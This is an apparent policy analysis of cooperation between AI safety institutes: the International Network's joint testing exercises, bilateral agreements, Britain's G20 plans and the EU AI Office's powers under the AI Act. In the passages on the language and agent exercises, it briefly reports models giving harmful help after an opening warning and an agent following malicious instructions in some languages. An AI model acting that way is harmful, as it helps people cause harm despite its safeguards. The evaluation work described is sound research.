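| Research systemic AI safety with the US institute | No mention |
| Work towards an MoU on AI safety | No mention |
| Exchange information on standards | The governments will work on interoperable standards |

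The renewal of 13 October 2026 prioritises standards, information sharing and technical cooperation. On standards, the governments want each country to be able to recognise security practices that follow the other's rules. A company that had documented its safeguards for British officials might then be able to reuse those documents in Canada. This is unlikely to happen soon, because the two countries have not yet chosen the subjects on which they want common international standards.

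The main addition is the use of "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". If UK AISI found that a new model could break into a power grid's control systems, describing the method in an ordinary email to Ottawa would be reckless. The intelligence agencies already have secure systems, security-cleared staff and rules about who may see a report, so British officials could warn Canada quickly without having to create these for the institutes.

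These channels do not release UK AISI from its contracts with developers. A warning might also reach a Canadian intelligence agency but not the researchers at the Canadian institute, who may lack the clearance to read it. In that case Canada could protect its power grid, but its testers would not learn how to find the same weakness in the next model.

Most of Britain's other partners could not use the same arrangement, because Germany, Japan, Singapore and Norway do not belong to Five Eyes. Australia does, although the published accounts of its MoU do not mention the alliance. Britain can exchange sensitive findings with these four countries through other secure channels, as it may do with Norway's cyber security agency. It would then have to decide separately what it could send to each country, and the country that most needed a warning might not have the best channel.

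## What do bilateral agreements add to the international network of institutes?

Most countries with bilateral agreements also belong to the International Network, whose members have run at least three joint testing exercises since 2024. The network has done more than any pair of institutes to explain why the same test produces different results at different institutes. But pairs have worked faster, and they can exchange findings about unreleased models that ten governments could not easily share.

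### The Network since 2024

The US Departments of Commerce and State launched the Network in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The American institute was the first chair. The hosts hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", according to NIST's fact sheet for the event, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, not for testing.

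In their *Mission Statement* (2024), the members chose four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries "at all levels of development". They qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so an institute could join without promising to share any particular result. The members probably needed that freedom because they included both voluntary testers and a regulator.

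A week after the launch, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether doubts about the American institute's future could hamper the new cooperation. The American role did shrink. When members met in San Diego in December 2025, Britain became coordinator and the group took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation, while MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* highlighted the missing word. The United States had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier, so the new title may have been easier for American officials to accept, although the members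 did not give this as a reason.

In February 2026 the network's members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. The members agreed, for example, that testers should state what they are measuring before they start and report how uncertain the results are. They had not agreed on how much to reveal about a test that others could misuse. The Americans were still taking part at this point, and NIST published its own notice of the list, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

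### What happened when several teams ran the same test

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Subject | American part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | Joint leader |
| Language exercise, first published February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; cyber tasks | Advice and analysis on the cyber tasks |
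| Agent exercise, July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (cyber) | Two unnamed models in each part | Agents using tools, in nine languages; cyber tasks | Not among the named participants |

The pilot's easiest test showed most clearly that differences in testing method can affect scores. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 the same set of school maths problems. Each showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute recorded 96.4%, UK AISI 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%.

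The three teams exchanged code and logs and read through the model's answers together. They found that the institutes had set different limits on answer length and used different rules for extracting the final number from the text. If the model correctly worked out that the answer was 42, the software could still mark it wrong because the model reached the length limit before writing its last line, or because it wrote "42.00" when the software was checking for "42". Once the teams corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

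The institutes found this only because they had tested the same model. If Singapore had tested one model and the United States another, a reader would have seen a gap of 6.5 percentage points and concluded that one model was better at maths.

The reading test produced a larger gap, though no team had made a mistake. UK AISI scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the American institute at 82.7. The teams had deliberately varied their instructions to the model to see how much this mattered. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the Americans refined theirs and asked the model to reason before answering. The British score shows roughly what a casual user would get from the model, and the American score shows what it can do with expert help. A government might reasonably want either score, but it would need to know which kind of instructions had produced it.

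The members applied this lesson within months. In the language exercise, they agreed on the prompts for the cyber tasks before starting, which saved time when reviewing the results, according to the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The rest of that exercise was harder to standardise. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, many of them requests for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations. A separate AI model marked the answers, and people who knew each language checked the marks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. The reviewers disagreed with the AI marker on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of those in Telugu, a language of southern India. Often the AI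 marker had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

A good translation did not guarantee a valid test either. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping a Canadian user would not have contributed to infringement there.

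Testing agents was harder because the institutes had to translate the software tools as well as the requests. Tools sometimes failed when staff translated a name in the task but not in the matching tool. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. But a pass did not always mean that an agent had been careful. The weaker agent did eight points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian team suspected that the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

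In the cyber part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia started from identical settings, and each then changed some of them. This time, rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference to the overall success rate. A higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model and not the other. (Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E in their detailed results and as Model F in their key findings. The detailed results include the data, so they are the better guide.)

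The teams also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A more capable agent might have worked around many of these faults, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do.

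### The guidance Britain promised

In April 2026, Kendall promised that in July Britain would publish best practice on evaluating AI models, Reuters reported. The Network completed its guidance in time for a July meeting in Seoul, held alongside a major machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as the Network's first.

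*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. It covers the use of existing tests in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, which make up much of the British and American institutes' work.

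To make results comparable, the Network advises evaluators to always mark answers with the same criteria and the same marker. How far they standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Two institutes could follow this sensible advice and still report 73 and 83 for the same model, as in the pilot, though they would have recorded why. The members also left the interpretation of results out of the guidance, although a shared approach to it was one of the aims in their mission statement.

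Three institutes published papers on the themes of the Seoul meeting. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a complete AI system, not only the model inside it. France's advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which results would change a decision. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as chemical and biological test data or new ways around safeguards. The network's members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

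### A pair or a group?

Two institutes can work much faster than the whole Network. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model came out, whereas the Network took twenty months from its launch to produce guidance on one kind of test. But these two institutes already had staff, tools and experience of working together. Having only two parties doesn't guarantee speed, as Britain and Canada have had an agreement since May 2024 and have not announced a joint evaluation.

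The Network and bilateral agreements are closer on trust than one might expect. Institutes in the Network have shown each other their code, logs and mistakes, which takes a fair amount of trust. Singapore, for example, let the others publish its uncorrected maths score next to the corrected one.

Secret and commercial information is easier to share bilaterally than through the Network. No member has reported using the Network to test an unreleased model, whereas UK AISI shared its pre-release results for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its US counterpart. A developer that lets one other institute see such results may not agree to share them with nine, especially if one of those is the EU AI Office. Governments also have secure channels with some allies that they could not open to the whole Network. If the members adopted Canada's advice, they would share most of their methods with everyone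 and the most dangerous details with only a few partners.

The Network is clearly better than bilateral agreements at including countries. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks with their own tools for the agent exercise and worked on the tests in Kiswahili. None of the bilateral agreements compared earlier includes Kenya. In the earlier pilot, the American institute tested Llama in fourteen languages but gave the worked examples only in English, which showed the limits of working alone. The members concluded that native speakers would make such tests fairer.

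Kenya is the network's only African member, and India is not a member. Singapore's staff therefore handled Hindi, a language with about 600 million speakers. They adapted the Kenyan tasks by replacing M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, with Airtel Money.

A group also copes better than a pair when one member loses interest. The United States led the launch and helped run the pilot, but was not among the participants named in the agent exercise eight months later, the largest the Network had run. Under an agreement between two countries, the remaining country would have had no partner to continue the work with. The United States still contributed indirectly, because the cyber teams used CAISI's version of Cybench, the set of hacking challenges from the 2024 UK–US tests.

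The Network could carry on easily because its members were mostly testing models that anyone could obtain. But when the White House asked American companies in 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI, the Network's other members could not have supplied Claude Mythos 5.1 instead.

### Do bilateral agreements fragment the field?

One objection to bilateral agreements is that each pair of institutes may develop its own methods, leaving the network without a common standard. Poorer countries would lose most, since richer governments have little to gain from signing with an institute that has few staff and no models to offer. Defenders reply that two experienced institutes can work out a method quickly and pass it on to the rest of the network.

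So far, the exercises give little support to the fear of fragmentation. The differences in the pilot arose between individual institutes, not between rival pairs, and they arose even though Britain and the United States had signed their memorandum months earlier. Most bilateral agreements are also too vague to create a competing standard. The complaint about poorer countries is stronger, because Kenya took part in the work through the Network and bilateral agreements would have left it out.

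The defenders' reply is only partly right, because most of what the Network has adopted came from single institutes. Britain wrote Inspect and Singapore provided Moonshot, the two main testing platforms. The new guidance draws mostly on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. The best example in the defenders' favour is the version of Cybench in the agent exercise, which probably grew out of the joint UK–US tests. But no published method seems to have been invented jointly by two institutes and then become the Network's standard.

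The network's joint exercises have also led to bilateral work. During the agent exercise, members noticed that agents could mishandle private data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore and South Korea decided to study this together, and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) presents the results. The institutes gave three agents twelve ordinary office and personal tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund. No agent completed all of them both correctly and safely.

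The two institutes agreed on the scenarios and the marking criteria, but each built its own testing environment to see whether that would change the findings. They also dealt with two problems from the larger exercise. To reduce arguments over marking, they preferred factual questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software), to vaguer ones about "sensitive information". If an agent failed before it reached the risky step, they marked that step as not applicable and counted these cases separately. Otherwise, an agent that failed to send the email would have been credited with keeping information secret.

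The group had found the problem, and two institutes had the time to work on a solution. The Network's planned guidance on agents will be a good test of the defenders' argument. If the members adopt the separate count, a method that two institutes developed together will become common practice.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants common standards among many more countries than the Network includes. LBC reported that Burnham, in a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He hopes to secure them through Britain's G20 presidency, which he was due to take over from Trump in Miami in December.

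The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico analysis, describes a planned "compact" for the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. Burnham has given MPs four principles for it:

- people should keep control of AI;
- laboratories should be open about new discoveries;
- someone independent should verify how developers manage risks;
- countries should get as much benefit as possible from the technology.

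British officials reportedly want to agree first on technical standards, which the companies could largely enforce themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, if at all.

The plan is still rough. Burnham and his staff were working on the principles the weekend before he presented them, and Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, said they needed much more work. The summit takes place in November 2027, which Burnham told MPs would be too late to agree on safeguards. Andrew Strait, who worked at UK AISI until August 2026, expected fully developed standards to take years.

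The American objection is more basic. Trump has said he would resist attempts to restrict AI, and his administration opposes international regulation of it. In its view, rules for the most advanced models would mostly restrict American companies, and other governments would help write them. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain cannot outvote the United States.

Britain could answer that companies also suffer when every country sets different rules, as the American government itself argued when it launched the Network. It might get the United States to agree on how to test a model, since the Network's guidance is voluntary and already follows an American document closely. But under Burnham's third principle, an independent body would have to verify how a company manages its risks, so governments would also have to decide who appoints that body and what happens when it finds a problem.

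Working through the G20 would also involve different countries. Its members include China and India but not Singapore, which led much of the Network's testing. Britain would have to win over China and India, which have had no part in the Network's exercises, and China may also resist formal regulation.

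## What may the EU AI Office sign and share?

The EU AI Office already works with UK AISI in the International Network, and both took part in the network's 2025 cyber tests of AI agents. The Office can share its own testing methods fairly freely, but it cannot sign an agreement in its own name because it is part of the European Commission. Outside the EU, it can share a company's confidential information only with "regulatory authorities", a term that probably excludes both UK AISI and the US institute.

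### A part of the Commission

An organisation needs legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties, before it can sign a contract or a treaty for itself. The EU has legal personality under its founding treaties, but the AI Office does not. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) set up the Office inside one of the Commission's own departments, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, and took its officials from that department's staff. The AI Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's updated copy of the Act, show that every reference to the Office means the Commission. The Office can therefore sign only what the Commission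 can sign.

Under the 2024 decision, the Office "contributes" to the Commission's cooperation with other countries and international organisations. It promotes the EU's approach to trustworthy AI, takes part in cooperation on regulation and governance, and helps carry out international agreements on AI rules. It must coordinate this work with the member states and follow existing EU positions. The decision does not give it the power to negotiate or conclude agreements.

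The Office's role in security is also limited. The same decision leaves foreign and security policy with the EU's diplomatic service, and the AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. The Office is therefore poorly suited to some of the work that matters most to the British and American institutes, such as classified testing.

### What the Office can demand from developers

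The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the AI Office may evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions. Four articles of the AI Act set out these powers in detail.

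| Article | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance | It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to source code if necessary, or appoint independent experts to do so | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks |
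| 93 | Request that a developer comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised serious concern about a systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

(Systemic risks are the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models.)

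A developer that refuses the Commission access to a model therefore risks a fine. But a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that companies could claim trade secrecy with very little evidence, while disclosure depended on what was "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define. Authorities might then have to go to court before they could see the material. This objection is weaker now that the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for withholding documents, but a company could still delay an investigation by contesting a request.

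The EU extended the Office's powers in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office also supervises most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. To supervise these systems, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. The amendment did not change the four articles on models.

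However, the Act mostly applies once a model is on the EU market. Research, testing and development before that point are outside its scope, so the Office usually can't compel a developer to cooperate until the model is released there. For example, it probably had no power over Claude Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations.

The most capable models are a partial exception. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Developers can learn this during training, so the Office may know that a model exists before its release, but the notification does not let anyone test it.

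### When do the member states have to approve an agreement?

To make a binding agreement on AI testing with Britain or the United States, the EU would have to follow Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This would be slow if the aim were only to exchange test software. The Council, where ministers from the member states meet, would authorise the talks and could give the Commission instructions. It would then authorise the signature and conclude the agreement, in most cases after the European Parliament had given its consent or opinion.

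The Commission's usual alternative is an administrative arrangement, a non-binding document between its services and a foreign authority. The services signed one with Singapore's digital ministry, according to EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*. Article 218 does not apply to non-binding documents, but the Commission cannot always sign them alone, as it learned in a dispute over Swiss money for Croatia.

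Switzerland had agreed to help poorer EU members in return for access to the enlarged single market. Because the Swiss could not accept a binding agreement, the two sides recorded the payments in a memorandum of understanding and added to it as more countries joined. In 2012 the Council asked the Commission to discuss a contribution for Croatia. The Commission secured 45 million Swiss francs over five years, and in November 2013 two of its members signed the addition on behalf of the EU, although the Council had not approved the signature. The Council did not object to the outcome of the talks, but it took the Commission to court over the procedure.

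In *Council v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide who could authorise the signature of a document that both institutions agreed was not binding. The Commission argued that it was only carrying out a policy the Council had already set, and that the treaties made it the EU's representative abroad. The Council replied that the decision to sign was itself a policy choice. Ten member states, including Britain, intervened on the Council's side.

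The Court agreed with the Council. It reasoned that the Commission's power to represent the EU does not include a right to sign whatever it has negotiated. Signing requires a judgment about whether the document serves the EU's interests in its relations with the other country, and the treaties assign that kind of policy-making to the Council. A mandate to negotiate is not enough, because the final text is unknown when talks begin. The Court annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a new decision replaced it, to avoid harming relations with Switzerland.

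The Commission would therefore need the Council's prior approval to sign its own version of the UK–US memorandum on behalf of the EU, even if the text created no legal duties.

The judgment applies less clearly to an administrative arrangement that the Commission's services sign in their own name. The Court was considering a document signed for the whole EU, and it stressed that the amount and duration of the Swiss payments were essential parts of EU policy. An arrangement to exchange test software involves no choice of that kind, so the Commission could argue that its services may sign one without the Council.

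Lawyers for the Council of the European Union had already argued otherwise in their note on the judgment, *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016). They argued that the ruling covers every non-binding document whose content involves the EU, even one presented as the work of a single service. They also concluded that the Council must approve both the opening of talks with a particular partner and the signature, although the ruling itself required approval only for the signature. The lawyers were advising the Council, which had just won the case, and they acknowledged that the full implications needed "further reflection".

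The content of an arrangement therefore probably matters more than its title. The Commission's services could most likely sign a text about exchanging methods, testing public models and holding regular meetings. Promising to accept British test results as evidence under the AI Act would be a choice about how the EU enforces its own law, so the Commission would be wise to ask the Council first.

### Who may receive confidential information?

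A signed arrangement would not by itself let the Office share what it learns from companies. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act must keep the information they obtain confidential. The explanation on the European Commission's *Recital 167* page covers trade secrets, national security, classified information, the integrity of legal proceedings and the effective application of the Act. Under the treaties, EU officials also have a separate duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs.

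The fifth paragraph of the article contains the main exception for other countries. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", but only where necessary and consistent with relevant international and trade agreements. They must also have concluded a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees an adequate level of protection.

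UK AISI could probably meet the requirement to keep secrets, since companies already trust it with unreleased models. It is less clear whether the institute counts as a "regulatory authority", because the Act does not define the term and no court seems to have ruled on it.

The ordinary meaning of "regulatory authorities" in Article 78 counts against including UK AISI. A regulator applies rules to companies, and Thurnherr and colleagues do not list this among UK AISI's functions. Article 2 also uses a broader phrase, "public authorities in a third country", for cooperation between police and courts, so the narrower wording in Article 78 looks deliberate. A company that has handed over its secrets under threat of a fine would certainly argue this in court.

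The best argument for including UK AISI is that the article exists to protect information. If Britain guarantees that protection, it should not matter much whether the officials who receive a file can also issue fines. UK AISI also belongs to a government department whose ministers make regulations. The second point is even stronger for the US institute, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which used its export powers against Anthropic in June 2026.

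If an institute could qualify through its parent department, almost any public body would qualify, because most government departments regulate something. The word "regulatory" would then exclude hardly anyone. The narrower reading, that the institute itself must regulate, is more likely to be right, and under it neither institute would qualify at present. Britain could remove most of the doubt on its side by giving UK AISI legal powers over developers.

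The EU and Britain have had an agreement on protecting classified information since 2021, but it does not solve the problem because a developer's trade secrets are usually not classified. The Office also cannot get around Article 78 by classifying a company's file and sending it to London, since the file would still contain the same trade secrets.

Article 78(4) is more promising for emergencies. Under it, the general duty of confidentiality does not affect the Commission's existing rights and obligations on "the dissemination of warnings", including in "cross-border cooperation". That phrase may cover only cooperation between member states. Even if it extends to Britain and the United States, the provision creates no new rights. The Office could probably warn another government about a dangerous model, but it would have a much weaker case for attaching the developer's documents.

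### If UK AISI finds a danger before release

Suppose an American developer gives UK AISI access to a model it plans to release next month. The testers find that the model can break into a water company's control systems without human help. The developer intends to sell the model in the EU, which has thousands of water companies.

UK AISI could give the AI Office the test, unless the British government had classified it. It could also explain how to set up the simulated control system and score the attempts. It might be able to give a general warning that the newest models are becoming dangerous to water companies. But there are so few leading developers that even an anonymous warning might reveal which one was involved.

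The result is harder to share. UK AISI would probably need the developer's permission before telling the Office that this model had passed the test, as it would before telling the US institute. A classified finding would also have to go through secure channels. The US institute would face the same obstacles if it had made the discovery.

EU law does not seem to stop the Office from receiving the result. If the Office obtained the information in the course of its work, it would have to keep it confidential but would not have to ignore it. The 2024 decision tasks the Office with collecting complaints and alerts about possible infringements. The Office could treat the British finding as a reason to look at the developer more closely, which gives the developer a reason to refuse permission.

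Even with the full result, the Office could do little more than call the developer and ask about the water system test until the model was on the EU market. Once the model was released there, the Office could request the developer's documents. If these did not settle the matter, it could use its own legal right of access to run the British test itself. It could then use its own evidence to request that the developer reduce the risk or withdraw the model. If the developer cancelled the EU launch, however, the Office would probably lose its power to act, even if the model went on sale in Britain.

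### If the AI Office obtains a developer's safety file

Suppose the model is on sale in the EU, and the Office orders the developer to hand over its safety file. The file includes the developer's own test results, a description of its safeguards, and a list of ways users have got past them. UK AISI would like to see the file because the list would save its testers weeks of work.

The Office could share the methods it used to check the file, as long as they did not reveal the company's secrets. It could also share anything the company had already made public. If the narrower reading of "regulatory authorities" is correct, it could not send the file to UK AISI. On the broader reading, the Commission would still need a confidentiality arrangement with Britain and would have to show that sharing the file was necessary. Saving British testers time might not be a good enough reason.

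The Office could instead send the file to a British regulator, such as Ofcom, which supervises online services. Ofcom is clearly a regulatory authority, but the Commission would have to explain why Ofcom needed the information. Ofcom could not simply forward the file to UK AISI, since the confidentiality arrangement would protect little if it allowed that.

The Commission could also appoint a specialist from the British institute as one of its independent experts under Article 92. She would be working for the Commission, so she could read the parts of the file she needed for the evaluation. The Act requires such experts to be independent of AI developers, so the Commission might ask how much her institute depends on their goodwill. She would also have to keep the file confidential, including from her colleagues in London.

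The 2026 amendment adds another limit. If the Office uses its new powers to investigate a chatbot or another AI system, it may use the information it gathers only for the purposes of the AI Act. Helping Britain improve its tests is probably not one of those purposes, unless the Office expects to use the results in its own supervision.

The simplest solution is for the developer to send the file directly to UK AISI. A company that already gives the institute access to its models may be willing to do this, and Article 78 does not prevent a company from sharing its own secrets. If the company refused, the Office might still be able to warn the British government that the model's safeguards were weak against requests about water systems. The model would already be on the market, so UK AISI could buy access and look for the weakness without the file.

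## What cooperation does the EU AI Office already have?

The AI Office's closest counterpart to the UK–US memorandum is an administrative arrangement with Singapore, which the Commission's services signed in November 2024. The Office had begun a technical dialogue with the American institute that summer. It does not seem to have signed anything with UK AISI, although British and EU leaders announced in November 2026 that they would launch a digital partnership that could cover AI safety.

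### The dialogue with the American institute

In the same week as the UK–US memorandum, the EU and the United States announced their own cooperation on AI safety through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for European and American ministers and commissioners. In a joint statement published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, they reported that the heads of the AI Office and the American institute had briefed each other on their mandates. The two bodies also committed to a dialogue, mainly to exchange scientific information.

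The first session took place at the Commerce Department in Washington on 11 July 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the American institute, and Lucilla Sioli, who ran the AI Office, led it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024), the session focused on ways to identify AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and "AI for societal good", which in practice meant weather modelling. Academics and civil society groups joined the discussion on watermarking, the practice of hiding a marker in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and its American counterpart also sent experts.

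Watermarks and weather models were fairly easy subjects for a regulator and a voluntary tester to discuss, because comparing them doesn't require a developer's secrets. The officials also discussed best practices and key risks, but testing models for dangerous capabilities was not a main topic. The British and American institutes had exchanged results on an unreleased Claude model only weeks before.

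It is unclear whether the dialogue continued after Trump returned to office in January 2025. NIST's notice, last updated that February, describes only the July session. The two bodies could still communicate through the International Network, in which the Americans were still taking part in February 2026. But by then the American institute also had the job of protecting US companies from burdensome foreign rules, which gave it a reason to be careful about what it told the Office.

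### The arrangement with Singapore

The EU and Singapore announced their arrangement on 20 November 2024, the day the International Network began work. It was signed by Joseph Leong, the top civil servant at Singapore's digital ministry, and Roberto Viola, the director-general of the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Their political superiors, Josephine Teo and Margrethe Vestager, exchanged the document at a meeting but did not sign it, which fits an arrangement made only by the Commission's services.

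*Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), an announcement by the Singaporean ministry MDDI, lists four bodies that are to cooperate under the arrangement. The European bodies are the AI Office and its parent department. The Singaporean bodies are the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre that Singapore has designated as its AI safety institute. The announcement also lists six areas of cooperation, most of which have a counterpart in the UK–US memorandum.

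| Subject | EU–Singapore arrangement, official summary | UK–US memorandum, published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Expertise and best practice on technology, governance, evaluations and research | Across the breadth of the institutes' activities, subject to laws and contracts |
| Joint testing | Assessments of general-purpose AI models | At least one exercise on a publicly accessible model |
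| Tools | Development of tools and benchmarks for evaluations | A shared approach to evaluations |
| Standards | Standardisation activities for general-purpose AI | Work with others on international standards |
| Research | Joint research on safer systems and on managing risks | Joint technical research |
| Trends | Exchange of views on new technology | – |
| Staff | – | Exploring exchanges |

The first area, information exchange, may extend to universities, think tanks and companies. Including them helps spread good methods, but it also suggests that the officials had in mind material they could share fairly widely. A warning about an unreleased model would have to stay within a much smaller group.

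The second area is joint testing. The parties intend to assess what general-purpose models can do, where they fall short and what risks they pose, "including challenges arising from deployment". That last phrase would let them study, for example, a model that handles personal data correctly in a laboratory test but reveals customers' records once a bank connects it to its database. The parties did not promise a particular number of tests or limit testing to public models, so an outsider would find it harder to tell whether they had done what they promised than in the British and American case.

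The third area covers tools and benchmarks, the software and standard sets of tasks that testers use. The fourth covers standards for general-purpose AI. These matter more to the Office than to a voluntary institute, because a regulator needs measurements it can defend if a company challenges them. The fifth area is joint research on making AI systems safer. The sixth is an exchange of views on technological trends, which demands the least and could consist of an occasional meeting. The two sides also left room to add subjects, as EU Reporter noted when it republished the Commission's announcement.

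Neither official account mentions the confidentiality arrangement that the AI Act requires before the Commission can share a company's secrets with a foreign regulator. Singapore might have an advantage over Britain here because IMDA regulates telecommunications and media, so it is more likely to count as a "regulatory authority". But the partners could do all the work in the six areas without confidential files, using public models and their own tests.

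There is less evidence of what the two sides have done. When they met in Brussels on 1 December 2025, they called the signing "an important step", reaffirmed their willingness to implement the arrangement, and said they intended to "continue exploring exchanges" on evaluating language models, according to MDDI's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* (2025). They named two possible participants: a European consortium for language technologies and SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. Both are better suited to testing how well models work in different languages than whether they can attack a power grid.

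A year after the signing, the two sides mentioned no joint test under the arrangement. In the same statement, they thanked each other for past regulatory exchanges on online safety, so they would probably have mentioned similar progress on AI if there had been much. The AI Office and Singapore both worked on the International Network's 2025 tests of AI agents, but they could have done so without the arrangement.

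### Digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Canada

The Singapore arrangement grew out of a digital partnership, a broad framework for EU cooperation on technology with friendly countries. Japan and South Korea were the first partners, in 2022. Singapore and Canada followed a year later, and Brazil joined them in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK rules out joining EU Digital Identity Wallet*. A council of ministers and commissioners usually oversees the work. Canada's council first met in Montréal on 8 December 2025 (Government of Canada, *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership*, 2025), about two years after the partnership began.

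It is less clear how much the partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Canada have contributed to AI safety, because they cover many subjects and their work on AI can include anything from data centres to training courses. In *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*, Blablová, Němečková and colleagues (2026) examined the EU's cooperation on AI with twelve countries, covering infrastructure, research and talent, commercial partnerships and government agreements. They presented this cooperation as a way to strengthen Europe's own AI capabilities. A country can help with that, for example by helping to build data centres, without comparing safety tests with the AI Office.

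The Office can talk to the institutes in these countries without a partnership, since all three belong to the International Network. The advantage of a separate arrangement like Singapore's is that it names the bodies responsible and lists work for them to do.

### Waiting for Mythos

In the spring of 2026, the Commission learned that it could count on little access to new models. Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers did. UK AISI tested the model that month. In May the Commission was still talking to Anthropic, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had held "four to five meetings".

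OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to another model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier welcomed the offer and called it an "ideal outcome" for the talks with Anthropic too. But The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he would not tell a journalist whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos.

The Commission also had to decide who would use OpenAI's model. Regnier named three candidates: the AI Office, its parent department and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. When another journalist asked how the Commission would prevent the model from being stolen through whichever body received it, Regnier promised precautions but didn't describe any. By then, UK AISI had been getting access to unreleased models for about two years and would have settled such questions long before.

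The Decoder concluded that EU regulators depended on companies to give them access voluntarily. That was true in May, when the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. Even the powers it gained in August may not have covered a model that Anthropic made available only to chosen partners.

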